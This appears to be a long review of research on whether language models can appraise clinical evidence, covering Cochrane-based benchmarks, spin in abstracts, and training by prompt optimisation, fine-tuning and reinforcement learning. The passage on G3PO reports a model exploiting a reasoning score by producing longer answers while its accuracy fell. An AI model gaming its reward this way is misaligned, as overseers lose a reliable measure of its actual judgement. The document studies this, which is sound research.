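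An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), looked beyond medicine and collected contentious questions on which online sources conflict. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025), it found that models often put surface relevance ahead of deeper reasoning. The questions had no settled answers, so the study couldn't show how often this led models to a wrong conclusion. Later researchers used Cochrane reviews, which provide an expert conclusion to compare with a model's answer.

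### The same studies, different conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions based on the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models received the studies behind each finding, as full text where this was openly available and otherwise as abstracts. The researchers kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers.

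The model gave its reasons and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data or uncertain effect. "Insufficient data" means no study had enough data to analyse that outcome for that comparison. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion. The basic prompt didn't mention study quality, so the model had to consider it unprompted.

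Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. A program that always answered "no difference" would have scored about 33%. Models that reason step by step did no better overall than those that don't, and fine-tuning on medical text usually lowered the score.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often answered "no difference" instead. To a patient, "no difference" implies that the treatment is no better than the alternative, while "uncertain effect" means that nobody knows whether it is. Accuracy also rose with the GRADE certainty of the evidence. This partly repeats the first finding, since reviewers mostly conclude that an effect is uncertain when the certainty is very low.

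Polzak and colleagues also tried prompting models to summarise each study, state its design and give it a level of evidence, then answer the question from those summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

However, this did not test GRADE. The levels in the prompt depend mainly on study design, with individual randomised trials near the top. Cochrane reviews consist largely of such trials, so most of the studies behind a question would get similar levels. The summaries may also have left out details that the stronger models would otherwise have used.

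### Scepticism or pooling?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies and repeat misleading ones that human experts would recognise. They base this on how accuracy changed with the share of sources that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed and 41% when none did.

A review can reach a different conclusion from every trial it includes, even when all of them are sound. Suppose three such trials of the migraine tablet each found weekly migraine in 40 of 150 people on the tablet and 52 of 150 on placebo. Each trial gives a risk ratio of 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.09, so a reader of any one trial might answer "no difference". Pooling the three narrows the interval to between 0.63 and 0.94, and the right answer becomes "lower". A model that judged the quality of each trial perfectly but never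 combined their results would still get this wrong.

The agreement labels are a further problem because they came from DeepSeek V3's own answers. The researchers had it answer each question from one source at a time, and counted the source as agreeing if the answer matched the review's. If a question has only one source, the label records whether DeepSeek V3 got the question right. The gap between 92% and 41% is therefore partly a comparison of the model with itself.

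Pooling can't explain all the errors, though. No model reached 60% on questions with a single source, where there is nothing to pool. DeepSeek V3's published answers show a mixture of causes:

| Comparison and outcome | Review | DeepSeek V3 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily testing or isolation for school contacts; any coronavirus infection | Uncertain effect | No difference | Overlooked missing test results and imprecision |
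| Methylphenidate or placebo; fatigue | No difference | Lower | Accepted a comparison of each group with its own starting point |
| Drainage or no drainage; cysts of lymph fluid | No difference | Uncertain effect | Didn't pool two conflicting studies |
| Closing an opening in the heart or drug treatment; stroke | No difference | Uncertain effect | Gave weight to secondary analyses of one trial |
| Chlorhexidine or dry care of the umbilical cord; newborn deaths | Lower | Lower, in bold type | The formatting made the answer invalid |

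All 24 models missed the questions on school contacts and methylphenidate, and their answers are consistent with the criticism that models are not sceptical enough. In the methylphenidate trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, which doesn't show that the groups differed from each other. On drainage and stroke, DeepSeek V3 was more hesitant than the reviewers. It could also spot weak evidence unprompted. On a question about a bowel disease of newborns, it was the only model to answer "uncertain effect", noting that the one study had 87 infants and two cases.

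The answer key also measures scepticism only coarsely. The right answer was "lower" whether reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome or "reduces" it. For the three sound migraine trials in the worked example, with a pooled ratio of 0.86 and an interval from 0.70 to 1.06, the right answer would have depended on the reviewers' conclusion. It would have been "no difference" if they wrote "no significant difference", "lower" if they wrote "probably reduces", and "uncertain effect" if they found the uncertainty too great.

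Polzak and colleagues also did not have a second expert team answer the questions, so nobody knows how often other reviewers would have matched the answer key. The best support for their conclusion is that models rarely answered "uncertain effect". The gap in accuracy between agreeing and disagreeing sources adds little support.

### Favourable wording

A more controlled way to test whether weak evidence misleads models is to keep the trial the same and change how the abstract presents it. Researchers call it spin when authors make a treatment look better than their results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably even though the trials had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. The abstracts came from an earlier study of human experts, whose researchers had also rewritten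 each one without spin.

In one pair, both versions give the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. (A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups.) The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the rewrite concludes that it was not more effective.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the experts in the earlier study, and every model was more susceptible to spin than the experts were.

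Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract can give different information. In another pair, the original reports a significant gain in detecting precancerous changes among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the rewritten version reports no significant difference across all the women. A reader who saw only the subgroup result would have some reason to think better of the method. But the experts read the same abstracts, and spin changed their ratings far less.

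The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, and the average across models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the models that were right more than 80% of the time rated the spun abstracts higher than would be expected from the experts' results.

Yun and colleagues then reduced the effect from 3.38 points to 1.94 by telling the models in the prompt which abstracts contained spin. Asking the models to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same response reduced it to 1.14. The gains were less consistent on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. Correctly telling the models which of these abstracts contained spin reduced the effect from 1.99 points to 1.05, but giving them their own earlier verdicts instead made no difference.

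An explicit appraisal step therefore helped with spin, although it didn't help the best models on MedEvidence. This may be because a model can check for spin by comparing an abstract's conclusion with its results, but can't learn much about a particular trial's flaws from a level of evidence based on study design. If so, specific questions like those in RoB 2 should affect a model's answers more than a general instruction to grade the evidence. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for these results to show whether this explanation is right.

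Spin also carried over into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then had three models rate the treatments from these summaries alone. Treatments were rated between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher when the summarized abstract contained spin, depending on which model did the rating. No people rated the treatments from the summaries, so the summaries' effect on patients is unknown.

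### Implausible treatments

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how far models defer to the studies they receive. They took the 203 MedEvidence questions whose answer was "higher", "lower" or "no difference" and replaced the treatment throughout each question and its studies with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance. They changed nothing else in the studies. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions, with "uncertain" as an option.

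Without the studies, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the original treatments, so to some extent they detected that the questions were odd. With the studies, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. One model calculated results for a trial's "ladder" group without comment. Another suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but in every model the share of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the original treatments.

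Some of these results are more worrying than others. A made-up word looks just like the name of a new drug, so it is reasonable for a model to accept those trials. Accepting a trial of bowling balls or mustard gas is a failure of common sense, but not necessarily a failure to judge the quality of the study, because the changes didn't affect the randomisation, the missing data or the analysis. A reviewer who followed RoB 2 strictly might give the altered trial the same rating as the original.

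A human reviewer would still suspect an error or fraud. The tools are therefore incomplete as a specification, since neither RoB 2 nor GRADE includes a direct question about whether a treatment could plausibly work. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should reject a surprising result. A model that rejected all of them would miss surprising treatments that work.

### Grading evidence without seeing it

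In two other studies, models had to state the strength of evidence without seeing the research behind it. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o turn each of more than 8,500 Cochrane review abstracts into a question, an answer and a label for the quality of the evidence (high, moderate, low, very low or missing). Given only the question, GPT-5 got the answer right 67.8% of the time but the quality label right only 38.8% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3% and 32.1%.

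The 38.8% measures how well GPT-5 could recall or guess a rating from the question alone, which a human reviewer would also struggle to do. Assigning a formal GRADE rating from the evidence itself is a different task. GPT-5 correctly answered 59.1% of questions from the least-cited reviews and 79.1% of those from reviews with more than 100 citations, which also suggests recall. A user who asks about a little-studied treatment, where caution matters most, is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer when the model relies on memory.

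Wang and Chen found a better result with recommendations from the American Heart Association. When asked to rate the evidence behind each recommendation from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for those based on the strongest evidence and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order is right, but the difference is small. The model may also have inferred a recommendation's strength from its wording, because guideline writers use set phrases to indicate strength. In Wang and Chen's example, a moderate-strength recommendation uses the phrase "is reasonable" for a test.

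Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models represent the strength of evidence internally even when they can't state it. He gave 22 open-weight models short medical claims and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. He then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to predict each claim's evidence grade, from high to very low.

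He measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a given grade, this is the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier scores a random claim with that grade as more likely to have it than a random claim with any other grade. A value of 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Averaged over the four grades, the median for the 22 models was 71.8, so the activations contained some information about the grades.

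The models' stated grades were much less accurate than the classifier's. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight worked examples, compared with 47.0% for the classifier and 25% for random guessing. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models carry a signal about evidence strength that they don't express.

His own checks show that the activation classifier had mostly learned which vocabulary went with which label in these sources. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, without a language model, reached 78.9, and adding the activations made it worse. When he trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0, close to chance. The activation classifier was also slightly less accurate than always answering "low", which would have been right 48.5% of the time because 1,501 of the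 3,093 test claims had that grade.

The comparison with the stated grades is also uneven. The classifier trained on more than 14,000 labelled claims, while the models received at most eight examples. About 96% of all graded claims came from a single database of trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded these by dividing the database's risk-of-bias scores into three bands and labelling the middle band "low", a convention the models had no way to infer.

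The main limitation is that the models saw only a sentence about a trial's findings and nothing about how the investigators had run it. No reviewer could rate the migraine trial from the sentence "the tablet reduced weekly attacks". The near-chance grades are a good reason not to trust a model to grade an isolated claim, but they don't show how well it would grade the same claim if it also had the trial report.

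### From the grade to the wording

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) comes closest to testing what a user would see, because it scored both the certainty a model stated and the words it used to describe the effect. Gumus wrote 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models from 2026 worked as agents, searching medical databases and reading abstracts before they answered. Each model answered every question three times, and in this part of the test it could find the Cochrane review itself. A separate model scored each answer against a list of criteria.

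The agents missed the direction of the effect in only 3% to 7% of runs, and they named a certainty level within one step of the review's in at least 96% of runs. But in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, their wording of the effect didn't match the certainty of the evidence. The table shows how often this mismatch occurred at each certainty level.

| Certainty in the review | Wording the criterion accepts | Runs with the wrong wording |
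|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

Among completed answers with the wording wrong, 78% were too strong. A typical one described the certainty as low, then stated flatly that the treatment made little or no difference. The agents had usually read the review, which contained the right wording. Of the 639 answers from agents that had read it, 114 (18%) still overstated the effect. Agents probably did well on very low certainty evidence because reviewers make the uncertainty their main conclusion in such cases, whereas the "may" that signals low certainty is easily lost in a paraphrase.

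The scoring is stricter on wording than on the grade. An agent that called moderate-certainty evidence "high" and then made a plain statement would pass on the grade but fail on the wording, even though its wording matched the grade it gave. This difference in strictness can't explain plain statements about low-certainty evidence, because calling that evidence "high" would be two levels off and would fail on the grade too.

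Nearly half of the answers with wording that was too strong plainly stated "little or no difference", and it is also debatable whether that overstates anything. No doctor had checked the criteria when Gumus published the results. Grading with a second model from another developer gave almost the same rate of wrong wording, 27.7% compared with 26.3%, so the finding doesn't depend on which of the two models did the grading.

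For 40 of the questions, Gumus also hid the Cochrane reviews and limited the search to articles available when the reviewers had searched, so the agents had to judge the evidence themselves. Average scores on these questions fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs ended without an answer.

The errors also shifted towards caution, which shows that models don't always err towards confidence. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten gave a lower certainty than the review and only two claimed too much. This caution may have been appropriate, because the agents could read only abstracts, which seldom contain the details or pooled results behind a reviewer's rating.

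One answer from this part of the test shows why an evaluator has to check more than the stated grade. The reviewers had found the effect very uncertain. The agent called the evidence high-certainty and reported little or no difference, but later described the certainty as low to very low. The scoring model accepted the later statement and passed the answer, but a patient who read only the first lines would have thought the question was settled.

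## Can a model be trained to appraise evidence?

Most models that researchers have tested against reviewers' ratings were given instructions for the task but not trained on it. Developers have tried to teach models to appraise evidence since at least 2016, when RobotReviewer appeared. Some have trained classifiers or language models on reviewers' ratings, while others have only improved the prompt.

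### A classifier, optimised prompts and shared assessment

RobotReviewer is a support vector machine, not a large language model. A support vector machine is a program that learns from labelled examples how to separate two classes. RobotReviewer's examples came from Cochrane's database of reviews, according to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, and Huang and colleagues count 12,808 trials. Given a trial report, it rates four RoB 1 items (sequence generation, allocation concealment and the two on blinding) and shows the text behind each rating. Its developers explain in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* that, unlike missing data, these items can be judged from the article alone and without calculations.

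They also merged "high" and "unclear" into one class, partly because reviewers often only want to know which trials are at low risk. A trial whose staff could see the next assignment therefore gets the same rating as one whose report doesn't describe concealment. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* cites figures showing that, even with only two classes, RobotReviewer agreed with people 65% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time.

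Developers can instead improve a language model's prompt, and an algorithm can do the rewriting. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used an algorithm called GEPA to write prompts for RoB 1. GEPA changes only the text of the prompt. One model rates example trials with the current version, then a second model reviews the results and proposes a revision. GEPA keeps a version unless another version beats it in every case, and continues revising the ones it keeps.

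For each RoB 1 item, the researchers supplied 30 excerpts from trial reports, 18 for training and 12 for validation, with equal numbers rated low, unclear and high. Each excerpt came with the relevant passage, the rating and a justification. They then tested the prompts on 100 trials against the ratings published in ten meta-analyses. GPT-5 Nano's ratings matched the published ones 79.5% of the time for sequence generation, 59.1% for allocation concealment and 30.4% for missing data.

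They also compared GEPA's prompts with three handwritten ones from earlier studies, running them all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GEPA's prompts had a median accuracy of 59% across the items, while the handwritten prompts had medians of 38% to 49%. But the scoring disadvantaged two of the handwritten prompts, which allowed answers such as "probably yes". The researchers counted these answers as "unclear", so a model that gave one for a sound trial got no credit. One of GEPA's largest gains was on selective reporting, where its prompts were right 78% of the time. However, the meta-analysts had rated 89 of the 100 trials low on that item, so always answering "low" would have scored 89%.

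GEPA's prompts scored 39% on missing data, below all three handwritten prompts (55% to 68%). The researchers note that converting the articles to plain text removed the flow diagrams that show who dropped out. The missing diagrams can't fully explain the low score, because the handwritten prompts did better on the same trials.

An advantage of this method is that people can read and edit the standard the algorithm extracted from the examples. Here the standard was strict. One trial report mentioned "pre-labelled envelopes", and the meta-analysts had rated concealment as low risk. The model rated it unclear because the report didn't mention whether the envelopes were sealed, opaque or numbered, and the researchers agreed with the model's rating.

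*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a person and a model complete RoB 2 together. The software finds the three paragraphs of a trial report most similar to each signalling question, and a model uses them to answer the question and explain its answer. The reviewer accepts or changes the answer and explanation, and code computes the ratings. The software saves every correction, so ordinary review work also produces training data.

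Two experts used ROBoto2 with GPT-3.5 on 276 trials in children. They kept 57.6% of the model's answers and replaced the rest. They rated 47 trials at high risk of bias, whereas the model's uncorrected answers would have put 101 in that category. The tool's search for relevant paragraphs was one weak point. In a separate set of trials that experts had assessed by hand, the top three paragraphs included the passage the experts had marked only 45.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more accurately when it read the whole article.

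The saved assessments can introduce some of the model's mistakes into the training labels, because a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first may accept it even if they would have chosen differently on their own. Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tested models only on the 245 trials that experts had assessed without a model's help.

### Fine-tuning on reviewers' ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues published TRoB-1 in November 2026. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The researchers compressed the original parameters, kept them fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, which takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model. They trained the model in two stages, first to rate and then to use a fixed output format.

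The training data consisted of 4,321 RoB 1 records for 1,753 trials, from 199 systematic reviews on diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each record pairs one item and its supporting text with a rating. When reviews had rated the same trial differently, two of the researchers agreed on one rating. The researchers excluded selective reporting because they didn't have protocols and registry entries for the training trials.

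The test used 24 trials published in 2025, six on each of the three training conditions and one from each of six other fields. Two experienced reviewers assessed the trials, producing 161 records. They agreed on 149 before discussion, and their final consensus became the reference standard.

Two clinicians who hadn't seen the reference standard then used TRoB-1 independently. For each record, the clinician chose the passage for the model to read. The model returned a rating, a quotation and a short explanation, which the clinician could keep or change. The table shows how often the ratings matched the reference standard.

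| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 52.2% |
| TRoB-1 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| TRoB-1 after the clinician's check | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| High-risk records found by TRoB-1 (of 27) | 15 | 16 |
| High-risk records found after the check (of 27) | 20 | 23 |

Of the 161 records, 110 were rated low in the reference standard, so always answering "low" would have scored 68.3%, about five points below TRoB-1. But it would have missed every high-risk record, and TRoB-1 found more than half of them.

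Part of the fine-tuned model's gain over Gemma 2 comes from formatting. With the second clinician's passages, 25 of Gemma 2's outputs were still invalid after retries, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Its valid outputs were right 61% to 62% of the time with either clinician's passages. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved the judgements by about 12 percentage points, with the rest of the gain on the second clinician's passages coming from more valid outputs.

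One clinician corrected 13 wrong ratings and the other corrected 18, and neither changed a right rating to a wrong one. However, no clinicians rated the trials without the model, so the study can't show whether it improved their ratings. It might even have made them less accurate, because each of its ratings came with an explanation supporting it. The clinicians' final ratings agreed on 77% of records, compared with 93% for the two experts who worked without the model. The experts were more experienced and had agreed on their criteria beforehand, so the model may not have caused that gap.

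The clinicians also did the most time-consuming part of the work, which was finding the passages. This took the first clinician 330 minutes, and checking the model's output took another 52. Including the model's running time, the total was 19 minutes per trial, about half of what the experts needed, though the experts could also consult protocols and registries. TRoB-1 can't use details outside the chosen passage. This may be one reason it did worst on "unclear" ratings, because a reviewer has to look through the whole report before calling something unreported.

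### Training by reward

TRoB-1 learned by imitating finished ratings. In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

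If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5. The successful answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. If all four earn the same reward, they all get an advantage of 0.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) compared two kinds of reward for rating risk of bias. The first rewarded the model when its final rating matched the reviewers'. The second also rewarded it at each step for addressing the right question and giving the right answer. Suppose a model correctly rates the migraine trial "some concerns" for randomisation but wrongly answers that the report describes concealment. It would earn the full reward under the first version but only part of it under the second.

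Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,425 ratings of full articles. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of published ratings, two from Cochrane reviews and one from other reviews.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of worked answers | 45.1% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
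| Reward for the final rating | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| Reward for each step and the final rating | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

Training with rewards worked much better than training by imitation, and rewarding each step added two to six points. The best model also beat much larger models without this training, including Llama 3.1 405B, on all three test sets. But its accuracy fell from 87.9% on CochraneForest to 60.7% on reviews from outside Cochrane. The researchers list CochraneForest as a source of their training data, so the model may have been trained on some of the same trials or reviews.

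Llama 3.1 405B generated the answers for the individual steps, though the team reports a human check of them. Code can verify only that a model's step matches the stored answer, not that the stored answer is right. The steps and rules also follow RoB 2, whereas Huang and colleagues list the RoBBR ratings as RoB 1. Since the middle ratings of the two tools mean different things, a model that applied RoB 2 correctly could lose its reward because the reviewers had used the older tool.

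*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) added a second model that scores the reasoning. The method ranks a group of answers first by whether the rating matches the reviewers' and then by the reasoning score, so a wrong rating with a high reasoning score can't rank above a right one. On the same three test sets, the method averaged 59.5, compared with 57.7 for rewarding the match alone and 60.8 for the earlier method that rewards each step.

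A version rewarded only for its format and reasoning score, not for matching reviewers' ratings, averaged 54.7, compared with about 35 for the untrained model. Much of the improvement from reward-based training may therefore come from learning to produce usable, well-reasoned answers rather than from learning reviewers' standards.

A model can also learn to exploit a reasoning score. In a mathematics experiment, the researchers added the two rewards together and trained for three times as long as usual. The reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the answers more than doubled in length, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With the ranking method, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. A model trained to appraise evidence might similarly learn to write longer critiques without making better judgements.

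### Faithful to evidence or critical of it?

Developers can also reward a model for basing its answers on the documents it receives. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu et al., 2026) did this for diagnosing heart conditions, using intensive-care patients' records and reference texts found by a search. A separate model scored each document by the probability that it supported the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicted the reasoning. This grounding score had twice the weight of a correct diagnosis in the reward. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

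This training makes a model more faithful to its documents, but the reward doesn't depend on whether those documents are trustworthy. Suppose a model received the report of the first migraine trial, which the reviewers rated at high risk of bias. The claim that the tablet reduced weekly migraine by 38% would earn a high grounding score because it matches the report. The conclusion that the true benefit is probably smaller would be more sensible but would earn a lower score, because the report doesn't imply it.

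Conflicting studies would also be a problem, because the grounding score comes from the document with the strongest signal. If a flawed trial supports a claim at 0.9 and a sound trial contradicts it at −0.7, the claim scores 0.9. Training for faithfulness alone could therefore strengthen the deference that Mo and colleagues observed when models accepted trials of bowling balls.

The simplest signal of trustworthiness is study design. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, use it in SCEPTER, a system that searches for studies relevant to a patient's case and drafts recommendations. SCEPTER's rule for weighing evidence is fixed in advance and involves no training. A model reads each abstract, extracts its claims and gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for methodological quality. The system then multiplies this score by a weight for the study's design:

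| Weight | Design |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Meta-analysis |
| 0.95 | Systematic review |
| 0.90 | Randomised trial |
| 0.70 | Cohort study |
| 0.60 | Case-control study, or a design the system can't classify |
| 0.55 | Cross-sectional study |
| 0.40 | Case series |
| 0.35 | Report of a single case |
| 0.25 | Expert opinion |

The rule usefully caps expert opinion at 0.25, however confident its wording. It also allows a good study to outscore a bad one of a stronger design. A cohort study outscores a trial if the trial's quality score is less than 78% of the cohort study's (0.70 / 0.90).

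Imagine a trial of the migraine tablet in which recruiters could see the next assignment and a third of the patients disappeared. A careful cohort study followed new users of the tablet and similar patients on another drug, and adjusted for the severity of their migraine. The result depends on how much of this the abstracts reveal:

| Study | Quality score | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, if its abstract reveals the flaws | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
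| Trial, if its abstract hides them | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Cohort study | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Abstracts seldom describe allocation concealment or explain why patients dropped out, so the trial would often win. A reviewer using RoB 2 would read the full report and rate the trial at high risk of bias. Under GRADE, evidence from such trials could drop two levels for very serious risk of bias, to low certainty, where non-randomised evidence normally starts.

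The weights also give meta-analyses the maximum score, even though pooling flawed trials doesn't remove their flaws. SCEPTER labels the evidence for a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, so two badly run trials would be enough. This approach is closer to the hierarchies that Stegenga criticises than to GRADE.

### Learning from reviewers who disagree

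Review teams often rate the same trial differently, and *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* points out that the same data could then lead to different recommendations. A model trained on reviewers' ratings can't learn a single standard if the reviewers didn't share one. How much the disagreement harms training depends on why the ratings differ.

Random labeling errors are a smaller problem than systematic ones. If 80% of the labels are right and the errors follow no pattern, training rewards the right answer 80% of the time and any given wrong answer at most 20% of the time. With enough examples, the model can learn the right answer and become more accurate than its labels.

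Differences in strictness are more harmful because they follow a pattern. Suppose 100 trial reports use the word "randomised" without describing the method, and reviewers rated 60 of them "low" and 40 "unclear" because their teams had different rules. A model rewarded for matching the labels will learn to answer "low" every time because that is the more common convention, whether or not it is the better one.

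The model could score even higher by guessing which team rated each trial. If the diabetes reviewers were lenient and the asthma reviewers strict, it could learn to rate diabetes trials leniently, which would not help it apply a new team's standards. Including each team's rules in the training examples would reduce this problem.

Some training methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than others. G3PO ranks answers first by whether they match the label, so a wrong label puts every correct answer below every answer that repeats the mistake. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge this and note that adding the rewards together would let the reasoning score partly compensate. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak argue that GEPA smooths out individual reviewers' habits by learning from many annotations. But they had only 18 training examples per item, which is little to average over, and their five runs produced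 five different prompts for each item.

One remedy is to use consensus labels, as TRoB-1's developers did where published ratings conflicted. Discussion can remove accidental errors, but the two people who settle a conflict still apply their own threshold. Discussion also can't help with trials that only one review has rated, since no conflict is visible.

Pronesti, Belz and Hou tried rewarding a model for each signalling answer, which replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. This can show where a disagreement lies, but the answers are noisy too. When two ROBoto2 annotators independently answered the signalling questions for 20 trials, their kappa was only 0.40, partly because one was stricter than the other. They reached full agreement after a meeting. ROBoto2's public dataset contains 8,954 answers to signalling questions, including those from the 245 trials assessed by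 hand, so developers could train on human answers at each step instead of another model's.

A developer could also label each small early trial by how far its result was from that of a later, large, well-run trial of the same treatment. Gartlehner and colleagues used later evidence in a similar way to test GRADE ratings, but not to train a model. RobotReviewer, TRoB-1 and the models that Pronesti, Belz and Hou trained all learned from ratings.

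Such labels would be closer to what risk-of-bias tools are meant to detect, but chance would also affect them heavily. The first migraine trial's risk ratio of 0.62 has a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.97. If a trial with thousands of patients later found a ratio of 0.86, the difference could be due to bias or chance, so a model would need many such pairs to learn which flaws matter.

The choice of trials could also mislead the model. Investigators are more likely to run a large trial if the early results look promising, and promising early results tend to overstate the effect by chance. A model could therefore learn to expect exaggerated results from every early trial, whatever its methods. It might also have memorized the later results during its original training and predict the labels without appraising anything, so in the test pairs, at least, the later trial would need to have been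 published after that training ended.

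## What is missing for clinical use?

Doctors and patients usually see a recommendation or a sentence about what a treatment does, and rarely the risk-of-bias ratings behind it. An appraisal error affects them only if it changes which trials the reviewers rely on, and that in turn changes the estimated effect, the certainty rating or the advice.

### From a wrong rating to a patient

The test of o3 by Gandhi and colleagues gives realistic error rates for the first step. Measured against the study's blinded panel, o3 had a sensitivity of 0.46, meaning that it flagged 46% of the high-risk trials. Its specificity was 0.69, meaning that it left 69% of the other trials unflagged. The panel rated 22% of trials high risk, so 100 such trials would divide like this:

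| | Panel: high risk | Panel: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3: high risk | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| o3: not high risk | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

A flag from o3 therefore carries little information. The chance that a trial is high risk is 22% before o3 reads it, 29% (10 of 34) if o3 flags it and 18% (12 of 66) if it doesn't. The reviewers who wrote the original meta-analyses also had a sensitivity of 0.46, so they would miss 12 trials too, but their specificity was 0.97, so they would wrongly flag only about two.

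Suppose reviewers used a model with o3's error rates to rate the four invented migraine trials, of which only the first is flawed, and dropped every trial it rated high risk. If the errors are independent, the model would flag the first trial and clear the other three only about 15% of the time (0.46 × 0.69³). The table shows how some of the possible errors would change the estimate for 1,000 people, of whom 374 would have weekly migraine on placebo.

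| Model's error | Trials kept | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Change in people with weekly migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Second, third, fourth | 0.86 (0.70 to 1.06) | 51 fewer (111 fewer to 21 more) |
| Misses the flaws in the first | All four | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.98) | 69 fewer (121 to 7 fewer) |
| Wrongly flags the second | Third, fourth | 0.84 (0.65 to 1.10) | 58 fewer (132 fewer to 38 more) |
| Makes both errors | First, third, fourth | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.98) | 83 fewer (142 to 8 fewer) |

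Suppose a guideline panel knows that the tablet makes one user in ten drowsy. It decides that most patients would accept this only if the tablet spared at least 60 people in 1,000 from weekly migraine. With correct ratings, the estimate is 51, so the panel makes a conditional recommendation against the tablet. If the model misses the flaws in the first trial, the estimate rises to 69, the interval no longer includes zero benefit, and the certainty is still moderate. The panel then recommends the tablet, and patients risk drowsiness for a benefit the panel would have judged too small if the ratings had been correct.

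Wrongly flagging the second trial barely changes the estimate but lowers the certainty rating from moderate to low, because only 142 events remain and the interval is wide enough for reviewers to take off two levels for imprecision. For a treatment with a clear benefit and few harms, that drop would usually turn a strong recommendation into a conditional one, and some doctors would stop offering a treatment that works.

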